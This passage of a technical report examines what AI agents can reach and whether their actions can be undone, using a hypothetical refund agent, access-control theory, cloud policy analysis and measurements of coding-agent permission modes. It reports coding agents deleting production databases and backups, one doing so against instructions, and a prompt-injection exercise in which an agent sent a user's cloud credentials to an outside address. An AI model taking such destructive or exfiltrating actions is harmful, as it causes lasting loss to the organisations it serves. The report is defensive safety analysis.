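| Shell | {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} | {8, 9, 10, 11} | {6} |
| Both | {3, 4, 7} | None | {1, 2, 6} |

Removing the database tool has no effect on R, because the shell lets the agent do everything the tool did. Removing the shell eliminates only outcome 12, because the agent can then no longer use the token to issue credentials. Removing both eliminates the excess, including the mass email, because the agent no longer has the addresses. But the agent also can't look up orders, so it would pay refunds without knowing what the customer had paid.

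The calculation therefore has to be about outcomes, not tools. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) reports a similar overlap between tools in one session of a commercial coding agent. It sorts the agent's tools by ten kinds of effect and examines whether each effect would still be reachable if every tool that had it, except the shell, were removed. Five would still be reachable through the shell: writing files, starting processes, using the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets from the environment. The other five, which included publishing and messaging a person, needed credentials that the shell didn't have. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because one author looked at one session and the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions.

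Software can trace routes automatically through an ordinary program. Takashita tried this on a trading application he had built, in which an AI component was not supposed to be able to place orders. The application's existing test searched the source code for names on a deny-list. He wrote a replacement that followed function calls from each place where untrusted input entered and reported any path to a function that was off limits from there. He then added eight security holes to a copy of the application. The deny-list test found two of them, and the path check found all eight, including a forbidden function under another name and a forbidden call made through an intermediate function.

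The comparison shows why searching for names fails. It is weaker evidence of how well the path check works, because the same person wrote the application, the check and the holes. The check also needs a finished program to read, but an agent with a shell can write and run new code during the task. The inventory for such an agent should include everything that the shell's server account and any readable credential allow.

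### What no general method can decide

The calculation of R stops because the list of items is finite. If an agent can create accounts, credentials or helpers, and these can create more, the list can grow without limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can determine what the agent can reach in every such system.

Their model of a system is a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are in certain cells and then performs one or more simple operations: it can enter or delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, this command lets the owner of a file share it:

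if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file)

In one example, Sam creates a file named Data and lets Joe read it. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell of the permissions table that didn't already contain it, so giving Joe read access is a leak, though a harmless one. A designer wants to know whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current table, could leak a right that shouldn't spread.

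In the proof, a protection system simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects, each of which owns the next, represents the machine's memory tape. Rights in the table record the symbol at each position and the machine's current state, and each command performs one step of the computation. Harrison and colleagues arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right can leak would solve this problem too, so no such algorithm exists.

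If no command can create anything, the table stays the same size and a computer could in principle try every possibility, but this can take far too long. A table with four rows, five columns and three kinds of right has 60 yes-or-no entries, and so up to 2⁶⁰ states, or about a billion billion. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem without creation is "complete in polynomial space", which probably means the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. They also found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but called such systems "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, report an error in the proof of how hard this single-operation case is and offer a correction.

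A more restricted model gives a much better result. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes a system as a graph whose arrows between subjects and objects are labelled with rights. Two special rights control how the others spread. If x has the *take* right over y, x can take any right that y has. If x has the *grant* right over y, x can give y any right that x has. Subjects can also create new items and give up their own rights.

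Whether x could ever obtain a right then depends on whether somebody already has it and whether a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects that holder to x. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a way to check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create unlimited new items. The tradeoff is that the rules are crude. The *take* right covers everything the other party has, so the model can't express "may take read access but not write access" or "may take this only if a supervisor agrees".

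Bishop also separates the spread of rights from the spread of information. A person without the right to read a document can still learn its contents if someone with that right copies them to a place the person can read. A search for ways information could be disclosed therefore has to trace where data is copied as well as who has permission to read it. Suppose a reporting program at the retailer writes customers' addresses to a log file every night, and the refund agent's shell can read the log. The agent could then export those addresses even if it lost all access to the customer table.

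The retailer may still be able to analyse its own system, because the undecidability proof only rules out a single method that works for every system. Harrison and colleagues say that people who verify operating systems have to work on restricted or individual cases. A designer can also choose a system that is easier to analyse. Bishop mentions a class of systems for which the leak question is decidable even though new items can appear. In these systems, nothing ever has more rights than whatever created it, and two types of item can't create each other. The retailer could apply the first condition to outcome 12. If a new credential can never carry more rights than the shared token, creating a hundred of them adds nothing to what the agent can already reach with that token.

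The retailer also has to decide which people to include in the calculation. The head of customer service could give the agent almost any right over orders, so if the calculation allows for everything she might do, nearly every outcome becomes reachable. Harrison and colleagues recommend leaving out "reliable" subjects, who could pass on a right but whom the owner trusts not to. It is sensible to leave her out, but more doubtful to leave out a junior administrator who grants access whenever a request looks official, since the agent can email him.

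Finding one working route proves that an outcome is in R, and anybody can check the route by following its steps. If no route has been found, the outcome may still be in R unless the analysis covered every possibility or deliberately overestimated what the agent can reach. If the retailer can't tell whether a program on the server accepts the shared token, it should count the program as reachable until somebody has tested it.

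### How cloud services compute effective access

Cloud providers already do part of this calculation for their customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers control access by writing policies, and several can apply to the same request. One may be attached to the program making the request and another to the requested file, and the customer's organisation may have set limits on both. The program's effective access is whatever these policies allow when AWS applies them together.

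An AWS tool named Zelkova translates each policy into logic. Take a policy that lets Ace, a role in account 111, read files from a storage area called Photo. The tool turns it into this formula, where p is whoever makes the request, a is the action and r is the resource:

p = "111/Ace" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ r matches "Photo/*"

A policy with several statements allows a request that matches at least one "allow" statement and no "deny" statement. Once this rule is written as a logical formula, a program called a solver can look for any request that fits it without trying requests one by one.

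Policies can interact, however, so analysing each one separately and combining the answers can give the wrong result. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show this with Ace and Photo. Photo belongs to a different account, so both sides have to agree to the access. Ace's own policy has to allow the request. Photo's policy has to allow it too, either by naming Ace or by naming account 111, whose administrator can then pass the access on to Ace. If no policy contains a matching "deny", the rule is:

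access = Ace's policy allows ∧ (Photo's policy names Ace ∨ Photo's policy names account 111)

| Case | Ace's policy allows? | Photo's policy names Ace? | Photo's policy names account 111? | Can Ace read the files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In case C, Photo's policy doesn't mention Ace, so someone who read only that policy might conclude that Ace had no access. Barnett and colleagues at AWS built a model that follows such chains of delegation and tested it against both the software that makes the real decisions and the public documentation. The tests revealed unusual cases that led AWS to correct its documentation, so even a customer who had read the earlier version carefully could have misjudged who had access.

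The solver's problem is hard in theory. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, places Zelkova's task in the same difficulty class as the leak question without creation. Yet by 2025 AWS had been using Zelkova in its live services for more than seven years, so worst-case difficulty evidently doesn't prevent a tool from handling the policies that customers actually write.

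AWS (2025) announced in June that its Access Analyzer, which already reported access from outside an organisation, would also list the users and roles inside it that can reach chosen file stores and databases. The tool checks this access daily. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, its findings about outside access show what the policies allow, whether or not anyone has used that access. When the tool can't tell whether a policy lets an outsider in, it reports the access anyway, because AWS would rather raise a false alarm than miss real access. Organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles can't use the analysis of inside access.

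If the retailer kept its order database on AWS, such a tool could be a good source for the credentials part of the inventory. It might reveal, for example, that a forgotten test program still has access to the database. But it works from policies, which don't show that the refund agent's shell can read another program's token from the server, or that its email tool will send a message to any address.

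### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Agent products add their own permission modes and reviews on top of the limits set by the operating system and cloud policies. In a September 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of these modes and reviews in 13 configurations of three agents that write and run code: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode.

They use "authority" for what a system's rules and software let its participants do in practice, so their "System Authority" measures reach. It differs from A because it doesn't measure whether an organisation wanted the agent to have that reach.

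Their list, Agent-599, contains 599 outcomes. Of these, 146 concern files and their contents, 107 execution environments, 99 software development and delivery, 83 computers, networks and services, 62 applications and business records, 57 identity and access, and 45 data systems. For each outcome, they looked for the groups of participants that could bring it about. A participant might be the agent, the human user or a second model that reviews the agent's requests. A **minimal sufficient coalition** is a group that can produce the outcome but couldn't if any one member dropped out.

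They illustrate this with a bank that wants to compensate a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition can make the payment. If he can pay directly, he is a coalition of one. If a reviewer has to approve his request, the only minimal coalition is the case handler and the reviewer. Adding a third colleague wouldn't make a minimal coalition of three, since the payment can go through without her.

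Let X be the full list of outcomes, and let X_C be those that at least one coalition can produce in configuration C. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition that can produce outcome x. The two main measures are:

System Authority: v = |X_C| / |X|

Authority Separation: m = (sum of m(x) over every x in X_C) / |X_C|

v is the share of listed outcomes that the system can produce, and m is the average number of participants needed to produce one. An m of 1 means that every outcome the system can produce needs only one participant.

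Chen and colleagues read the source code of fixed versions of the three products and ran the operations in controlled environments with synthetic data. They supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves to follow what happened after an approval. The 599 outcomes across 13 configurations gave 7,787 records. Each record contains either a route that worked, with an argument that no smaller group would do, or the reason every known route failed.

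| Configuration | One participant | Two | Three | Outcomes produced | v | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 318 | 279 | 0 | 597 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 0 | 597 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
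| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 552 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 552 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 552 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 552 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 552 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 552 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 76 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
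| Gemini, Plan with Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 76 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

Full Access adds only two outcomes to those Codex can reach in the two approval modes: changing a password and activating a group membership. The large difference is in how many participants an outcome needs. In the approval modes, the agent can produce 318 outcomes alone, and another 279 also require a reviewer. The reviewer is the user in "Ask for approval" and a second model in "Approve for me". The average number of participants per outcome is therefore (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467. In Full Access, the agent can produce all 599 outcomes alone, so the share of the list it can produce without anybody's agreement rises from 53% to 100%.

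OpenCode, a product in actual use, has a Build mode for doing the work and a Plan mode meant mainly for planning it. In Plan, the main agent can't use the ordinary file-editing tool, but it keeps the shell and can pass work to helper agents that have one too. Both modes produce the same 537 outcomes, all with a single participant. As with the refund agent's missing database tool, removing the editing tool doesn't reduce what the agent can reach.

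Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, and there the name describes the mode more accurately. It removes the shell, and the number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Someone who had used Plan mode safely in one product might reasonably expect the same protection in the other and be wrong about several hundred outcomes.

Gemini's other modes all produce the same 552 outcomes, but the user must confirm 473 of them in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and seven in Yolo. Turning on Model Review adds a second model as a participant for all but 11 outcomes. m doesn't measure how much protection a reviewer provides, because it counts careless and careful reviewers the same.

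The average m is easy to misread when v also changes, because it covers only outcomes that the system can produce. Gemini's Plan mode has an m of 1.092, compared with 1.857 in Default mode. Plan's m is lower because Plan has dropped most of the outcomes that needed confirmation, not because it is less protected. The agent can produce 69 outcomes alone in Plan, compared with 79 in Default.

Chen and colleagues also score each participant, which is useful for assessing the helper agents in the inventory. For an outcome x, let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes participant p. The participant's score is the average of 1/d(p, x) over all the outcomes in the list, counting zero for those that p can't help produce. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the main agent scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. A helper that it starts also scores 0.764, and the main agent's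 score doesn't fall. The helper can do the same things independently, so starting one adds another agent with the same reach without adding a check on that reach.

A helper's name can also be misleading. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking around a codebase, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's Investigator scores only 0.115, because it can do little except read. An inventory that listed both as "read-only research helper" would be badly wrong about Explore.

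These numbers have several limitations. The preprint covers particular versions of three products, and an update could change the results. All 599 outcomes have the same weight, so reading one protected file counts as much as replacing a running application. A different list of outcomes would give different percentages. The measures cover only whether an outcome is possible, so one that an agent would produce once in a million tasks counts the same as one it produces every day. The test environments also had certain accounts and credentials already set up, and an agent on a computer without them would reach less.

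It is also hard to prove that no route exists. If Chen and colleagues missed one, the true v could be higher than they report, and an outcome could need fewer participants. So the finding that OpenCode's Plan mode can produce 537 outcomes is better supported than the finding that Gemini's can produce only 76, because the researchers found working routes to the 537 but could have missed routes that would raise the 76.

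The same formulas work for the refund agent. It can produce ten of its twelve outcomes, so v = 10/12, or 0.83. It can produce all ten alone, so m = 1. These include refunds between £50 and £500 (outcome 4), for which the retailer wants a coalition of the agent and a supervisor. If the payment system blocked these refunds until a supervisor approved them, v would stay the same and m would rise to 11/10, or 1.1.

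But the retailer shouldn't try to make v as small as possible. An agent that could do exactly what its authority record allows could produce six of the twelve outcomes, giving it a v of 0.5. A badly configured agent that could produce only the five unauthorised outcomes and outcome 1 would also have a v of 0.5. The retailer has to compare R with A outcome by outcome to tell the two agents apart.

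## Grading actions by whether their consequences can be undone

Comparing R with A shows which outcomes the refund agent shouldn't be able to produce, but not which ones to worry about first. Without authority, the agent can change the refund limits or send the customer table to a stranger. Someone can restore the limits in a minute, but can't undo the disclosure once the stranger has the table.

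### Four grades

Researchers have proposed several scales of reversibility. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) separates actions that software can undo, actions that leave a limited loss somebody can pay for, and actions whose harm nobody can limit in advance. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes that run from "no effect" to "irreversible". The scale below keeps the distinction between undoing a harm and paying for it, and adds a grade for harm that someone can stop but not reverse.

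| Grade | What someone can do afterwards | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed exactly | Put everything back as it was | Restore an overwritten file from a saved copy | Nothing, if nobody used the wrong version in the meantime |
| Compensated | Make good the loss with a further action | Claw back a mistaken refund | Fees, delay and anything the customer doesn't return |
| Contained | Stop the harm from growing | Revoke a leaked key | Whatever somebody has already done with the key |
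| Final | Nothing that removes the harm | Disclose a customer's address, send a message, unlock a door | All of it |

Only the first two grades count as recoverable. Sending a message stays in the final grade even after the sender deletes the message, because somebody may have read it. Waghmare and Sufi likewise class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

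The grade reflects whether an action can be undone, not how bad its outcome is. An email with a misspelt greeting can't be unsent but does little harm, while a large mistaken payment may be recoverable and still leave a company unable to pay its staff that week. Approval doesn't change the grade either. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A supervisor's approval of a £200 refund doesn't make the money easier to recover.

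### When an action counts as recoverable

An action is recoverable if four conditions hold:

- a recovery action exists;
- the data it needs survive;
- someone other than the agent can run it and is entitled to;
- it finishes before the loss becomes final.

Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party that acted must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They grade a repair lower if it needs a human because they want to know whether the agent can safely act alone. The list above requires someone other than the agent to make the repair because an agent that has misread the situation, or is following an attacker's instructions, may make things worse by trying.

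A backup that the agent can delete fails the condition that the data survive. Suppose the retailer copies its order database every night to a folder on the company server. The agent's shell can delete that folder, so one mistaken clean-up, or one hidden instruction in a ticket, could remove both the orders and the copy, even if the backup had passed every test until then. Deleting the orders is recoverable only if deleting their backup is outside R.

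### Deleted databases and deleted backups

Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's coding agent ran into a credential mismatch in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database. The cloud host, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume and did not ask for confirmation, so a single request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

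A three-month-old backup survived. The founder, Jer Crane, worked with customers to rebuild the bookings made after it from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, which other companies stored on systems the agent couldn't reach. Kamel (2026) reported in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* that the outage lasted about 30 hours and that the newer data was permanently lost. That report appeared on 28 April, only days after the deletion, so it doesn't rule out a later recovery.

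In another 2026 case, Alexey Grigorev lost 2.5 years of records from his DataTalks.Club website. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* explains that he was using a coding agent with Terraform, a program that creates or destroys server setups from a written description. While the agent was clearing up duplicates, he gave it a file describing his existing systems, and it ran a "destroy" command on everything in the file. The command also deleted the snapshots he was relying on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. He has since added protection against deletion, scheduled regular tests to check that the database can be restored, and stopped the agent from running Terraform commands.

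DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, also cites a July 2025 case in which an agent made by Replit deleted a production database after being told not to. The case is evidence that instructions are a weak safeguard, but it doesn't help establish whether such a deletion can be undone, because the group doesn't describe what was restored.

### A recovery point is not permission to continue

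Restoring the data still leaves open what the agent should do next, which *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) treats as a separate decision. In the paper's example, an agent editing a document saves an approved version as checkpoint A, then an experimental edit as checkpoint B. B fails a check, and soon afterwards a tool call fails. Starting over would repeat good work, and restoring B would bring back the rejected edit, so the agent should resume from A, provided A's approval still applies.

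Even resuming from A may be wrong if the failed call changed something outside the document, because a retry could make the same change twice. Zhang and Liu therefore assess the starting point and the next action together. Let S be the saved states, and call a state supported if the current evidence and rules allow the agent to start from it. The permitted continuations are:

P = {(s, r) : s is in S, s is supported, and action r is allowed from s after this failure}

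The system either grants one of these pairs or withholds permission, in which case it stops or asks a person. A supported state may have no permitted action. The rules must also specify when the system has to continue, because otherwise a system that always stopped would pass every test.

Suppose the refund agent requests a £32 refund and the connection times out. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) does not accept an error message as proof that a call had no effect. If the agent is restored from a snapshot taken before the request, it will have no record of it and will send it again, even if the snapshot is sound. The system should withhold permission to retry until someone has checked with the payment provider whether the first refund went through.

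Zhang and Liu used real files to test which version a system resumes from. They had a model produce 20 faulty edits, saved each one after an approved version, and simulated a time-out. In all 20 cases, a system that restored the newest version chose the faulty edit, while one that followed the rules chose the approved version. A model then repaired each document, and all 40 final files passed their checks, so the final files alone would not have shown that half the runs had started from a forbidden version.

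They tested permission separately, running 18 cases twice each. The system continued in all 12 runs where the rules required it to and stopped in all 24 where they forbade continuing. In another test, they replaced the component that requests actions with one that widened its own policy. The checker accepted the resulting run when that component supplied the checker's copy of the policy, and rejected it when the checker used a copy saved before the component started. The forbidden action happened both times, and rejecting the run afterwards didn't undo it.

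These perfect scores are weak evidence about ordinary use. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and built the file cases so that the newest version was always the wrong one. They didn't measure how often agents resume from a bad state in practice, or examine how an organisation should decide which states are sound.

In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it, because stopping a system needs less evidence than restarting it. Under this rule, any supervisor at the retailer could pause the refund agent at once, but restarting it would need new evidence and someone else's approval.

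### Making actions easier to undo

An organisation can often improve an action's grade by changing how its systems carry the action out.

The simplest way to undo an action is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the state taken before the action. The agent's history must be restored along with the files, or it will contain descriptions of work that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. Snapshots also save work. When one of Zhang and Liu's scripted tasks failed at the eighth step, starting again took 16 step attempts in total, while resuming from a checkpoint took nine.

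However, rolling back can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi edited a file, added a later change by another writer, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later change in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the changes were in different paragraphs. In the four where both changes were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for somebody to sort out.

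Staged writes avoid the need to roll back. As Safin and Balta describe them, the agent writes a draft or pending record, and a separate step makes it official. If the draft is wrong, somebody discards it and the official record never changes. The refund agent could add refunds to a pending list, but this would protect the retailer much less if the agent could also release the payments.

Delaying messages and payments leaves time to cancel them. *Janus* (2026) describes a system called Cordon that holds external effects in an outbox and checks the whole task before releasing them. This can reveal a harmful combination that checking each message separately would miss.

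A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. The system checks the task's effects before they spread, and rolls them back or compensates for them if they fail the check. This is easiest inside one database. If a retailer rolls back its own records after a refund, the payment provider has still paid the customer.

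Engineers use a saga for work across several systems. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into smaller transactions and gives each one a compensating operation that undoes its effects. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't book a car, the system cancels the hotel and the flight. RAC criticises an earlier system for relying on a language model to find the inputs for these operations, because the model can make mistakes in the repair too. Having an engineer define them in advance is safer.

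*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### How often recovery works

Many agents are left to repair their own mistakes, and the available measurements suggest they do it badly. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents in AppWorld, a test environment where agents write code to operate simulated shopping, email and payment applications. Sometimes the code fails after some of its changes have taken effect. The agent then receives an error, rewrites the code and carries on.

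Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 such episodes from ten models and compared the databases before the failure, after it and at the end. They confirmed that some changes had taken effect in 145 episodes, and could judge the result in 143. In 30 of these, the agent did harm while recovering that remained at the end. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Of the harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an earlier effect, four deleted something, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Some of the new mistakes might have happened without any failure. Nearly all the confirmed episodes involved the shopping application.

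Engineers usually prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result. In a pilot with 17 episodes, keys chosen by the model didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key each time. Keys derived from the content of a request could have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 episodes they would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, if a customer returns two identical £20 mugs separately, a retailer owes two identical refunds, but a key based on content could treat the second as a repeat of the first.

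Other measurements of recovery are also discouraging. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and reports an average recovery rate below 1% in one part of its evaluation. Even the most capable models didn't recover completely. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, since both recovery and completion are more likely on easier tasks.

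Results are better when the surrounding software, rather than the agent, restores the earlier state. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), when a tool failed, the software returned the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn. After each type of failure late in a task, agents then completed 27 of 30 goals correctly in one version of the method and 29 of 30 in another. These experiments used different tasks and definitions of success, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but together they support having something other than the agent handle recovery.

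### How much can go wrong before anyone notices

Whether the retailer can recover from an error also depends on how often the agent repeats it. For repeated errors:

loss = rate × time to detection × value per action

If the refund agent pays 30 wrong refunds a minute at £40 each, and somebody notices after 20 minutes, the loss is 30 × 20 × £40 = £24,000. The table compares ways to reduce this loss.

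| Change | Wrong refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | £24,000 |
| Somebody notices after 10 minutes | 300 | £12,000 |
| Cap of 50 refunds a day | 50 | £2,000 |
| Each refund waits 30 minutes, and staff cancel the queue when they notice | 0 | £0 |

The agent reaches the cap in 100 seconds, so that day's loss is the same whether somebody notices after 20 minutes or six hours. If nobody notices for three days, the total loss rises to £6,000. Capping the total amount would be better than capping the number of refunds, because 50 refunds of £50 would exceed the £2,000 daily limit in the authority record. The delay and the cap may also make customers who are owed money wait half an hour or until the next day.

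The formula is little help when one action can cause the whole loss. PocketOS lost its database in a single request, so even a cap of one such request a day would not have prevented the loss.

Joint guidance from ASD and five cyber agencies in partner countries gives an example of how detection can take longer than expected. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. In the audit logs, this activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work, so the organisation is slow to notice.

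The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval for those with a high impact or that are hard to reverse. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. By this standard, the refund agent is a doubtful first project, since it reads customers' addresses and pays out money. It would be more cautious to start with an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to release.

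### When the grade is wrong

A grade is a prediction about what someone will be able to undo, and it is often wrong. Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue of tools listed a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, as exactly reversible. The standard undo command worked in ordinary cases, but when a merge was pending it lost the record of the merge. They also typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. The text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the catalogue's grades with help from an AI system, he kept 75 and made 67 more severe.

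Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to a result that can't be undone. An agent may be allowed to read a file and to send a message, but sending the file's contents can be a disclosure. In an example from Han and Boyle, one agent keeps an approved delivery route, another repairs a broken communication link, and a third dispatches vehicles. Each stays within its permissions, yet together they send vehicles into a region that a supervisor has closed. Repetition has a similar effect. The retailer can recover one £40 refund, but it may never recover 600 of them from 600 customers.

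*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores actions from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible) and gives a sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step. A sequence whose steps score 1, 0.9 and 0 therefore scores 0. This rule catches an irreversible step hidden among reversible ones, but it misses harm that arises only from the combination of steps.

Waghmare and Sufi address one such combination. Once an agent has read data, their software treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested this rule on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, but no agent ran with it in place. The rule would have paused the agent for approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would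 have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. It caught the 11 extra attacks because it counts visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data.

Grading every action as irreversible would be safer but could make the agent useless. Kang and colleagues blocked actions that scored below 0.8 and compared six models on three kinds of customer-service task. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On retail tasks, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed work but not prevented harm, so they show only part of the trade-off.

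The objection is strong against a grade attached to a tool's name but weaker against a grade for a specific outcome in a given configuration, especially if someone has carried out the recovery and timed it. Until someone has, the cautious choice is to treat the outcome as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does with any call it doesn't recognise.

### The refund agent's outcomes, graded

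The table assumes that the payment provider can cancel a refund until it settles that evening, and that the nightly backup is still on the company server.

| No. | Outcome | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the order on the ticket | Nothing to undo | Reading changes nothing, but sending the details to the wrong person would be final |
| 2 | Read that customer's contact details | Nothing to undo | As for outcome 1 |
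| 3 | Refund up to £50 | Compensated | Staff can cancel it before it settles, or ask the customer to repay it |
| 4 | Refund £50 to £500 | Compensated | As for outcome 3, with more at stake |
| 5 | Refund above £500 | Compensated, if it became reachable | As for outcome 3, but the provider currently refuses |
| 6 | Cancel an unshipped order | Reversed exactly, if it became reachable | A clerk can reinstate the order while the goods are in stock |
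| 7 | Email that customer | Final | She may have read it |
| 8 | Email all customers | Final | Some of them will have read it |
| 9 | Export the customer table | Final | Nobody can make the recipient forget or delete it |
| 10 | Delete order records | Final | The agent can also delete the backup |
| 11 | Change the refund limits | Reversed exactly | The authority record has the right figures, though staff must recover any wrong refunds separately |
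| 12 | Create a new credential | Contained | An administrator can revoke it but can't undo what somebody has done with it |

Three of the five outcomes in the agent's excess reach (8, 9 and 10) are final. Outcome 10 is the easiest to improve. The retailer can move the nightly backup to a store that neither the shell nor the shared token can open, and give an administrator the right to restore it. After a deletion at noon, the retailer would then be missing only that morning's orders, and staff could rebuild many of those from payment records and confirmation emails. No backup helps with outcomes 8 and 9, so the retailer has to remove them from R.

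The retailer can't remove outcome 7, because answering customers is part of the agent's job. But it can hold each email in an outbox for half an hour so someone has time to cancel it.

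## Removing reach with sandboxes and network limits

An instruction in the refund agent's prompt can't remove an outcome from R, so the retailer has to make any attempt at that outcome fail. A sandbox does this by limiting which files, processes and network addresses a program can access. If the operating system doesn't allow the program to open a file, a command to open it fails regardless of what the agent intended or who persuaded it.

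In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, a researcher sent an employee a phishing email containing a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the safeguards around the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have helped. This was one prompt in one exercise, so the rate is weak evidence about other attacks.

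Blocking tools one at a time is less effective than using a sandbox. Chen and colleagues found that a shell can do what many other tools do, and a sandbox limits everything the shell runs.

### One command, layer by layer

Suppose the refund agent downloads a script that turns photographed receipts into text, and runs it with one shell command. Someone has hidden lines in the script that read the shared token and send it to a stranger.

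The script has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a connection. Process restrictions determine which calls the kernel accepts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how the coding product Cursor uses two Linux kernel features, seccomp to block unsafe calls and Landlock to restrict access to files. The restrictions also need to cover any program the script starts, or the script could avoid them by starting another program. The script needs only ordinary calls to read a receipt, so it runs.

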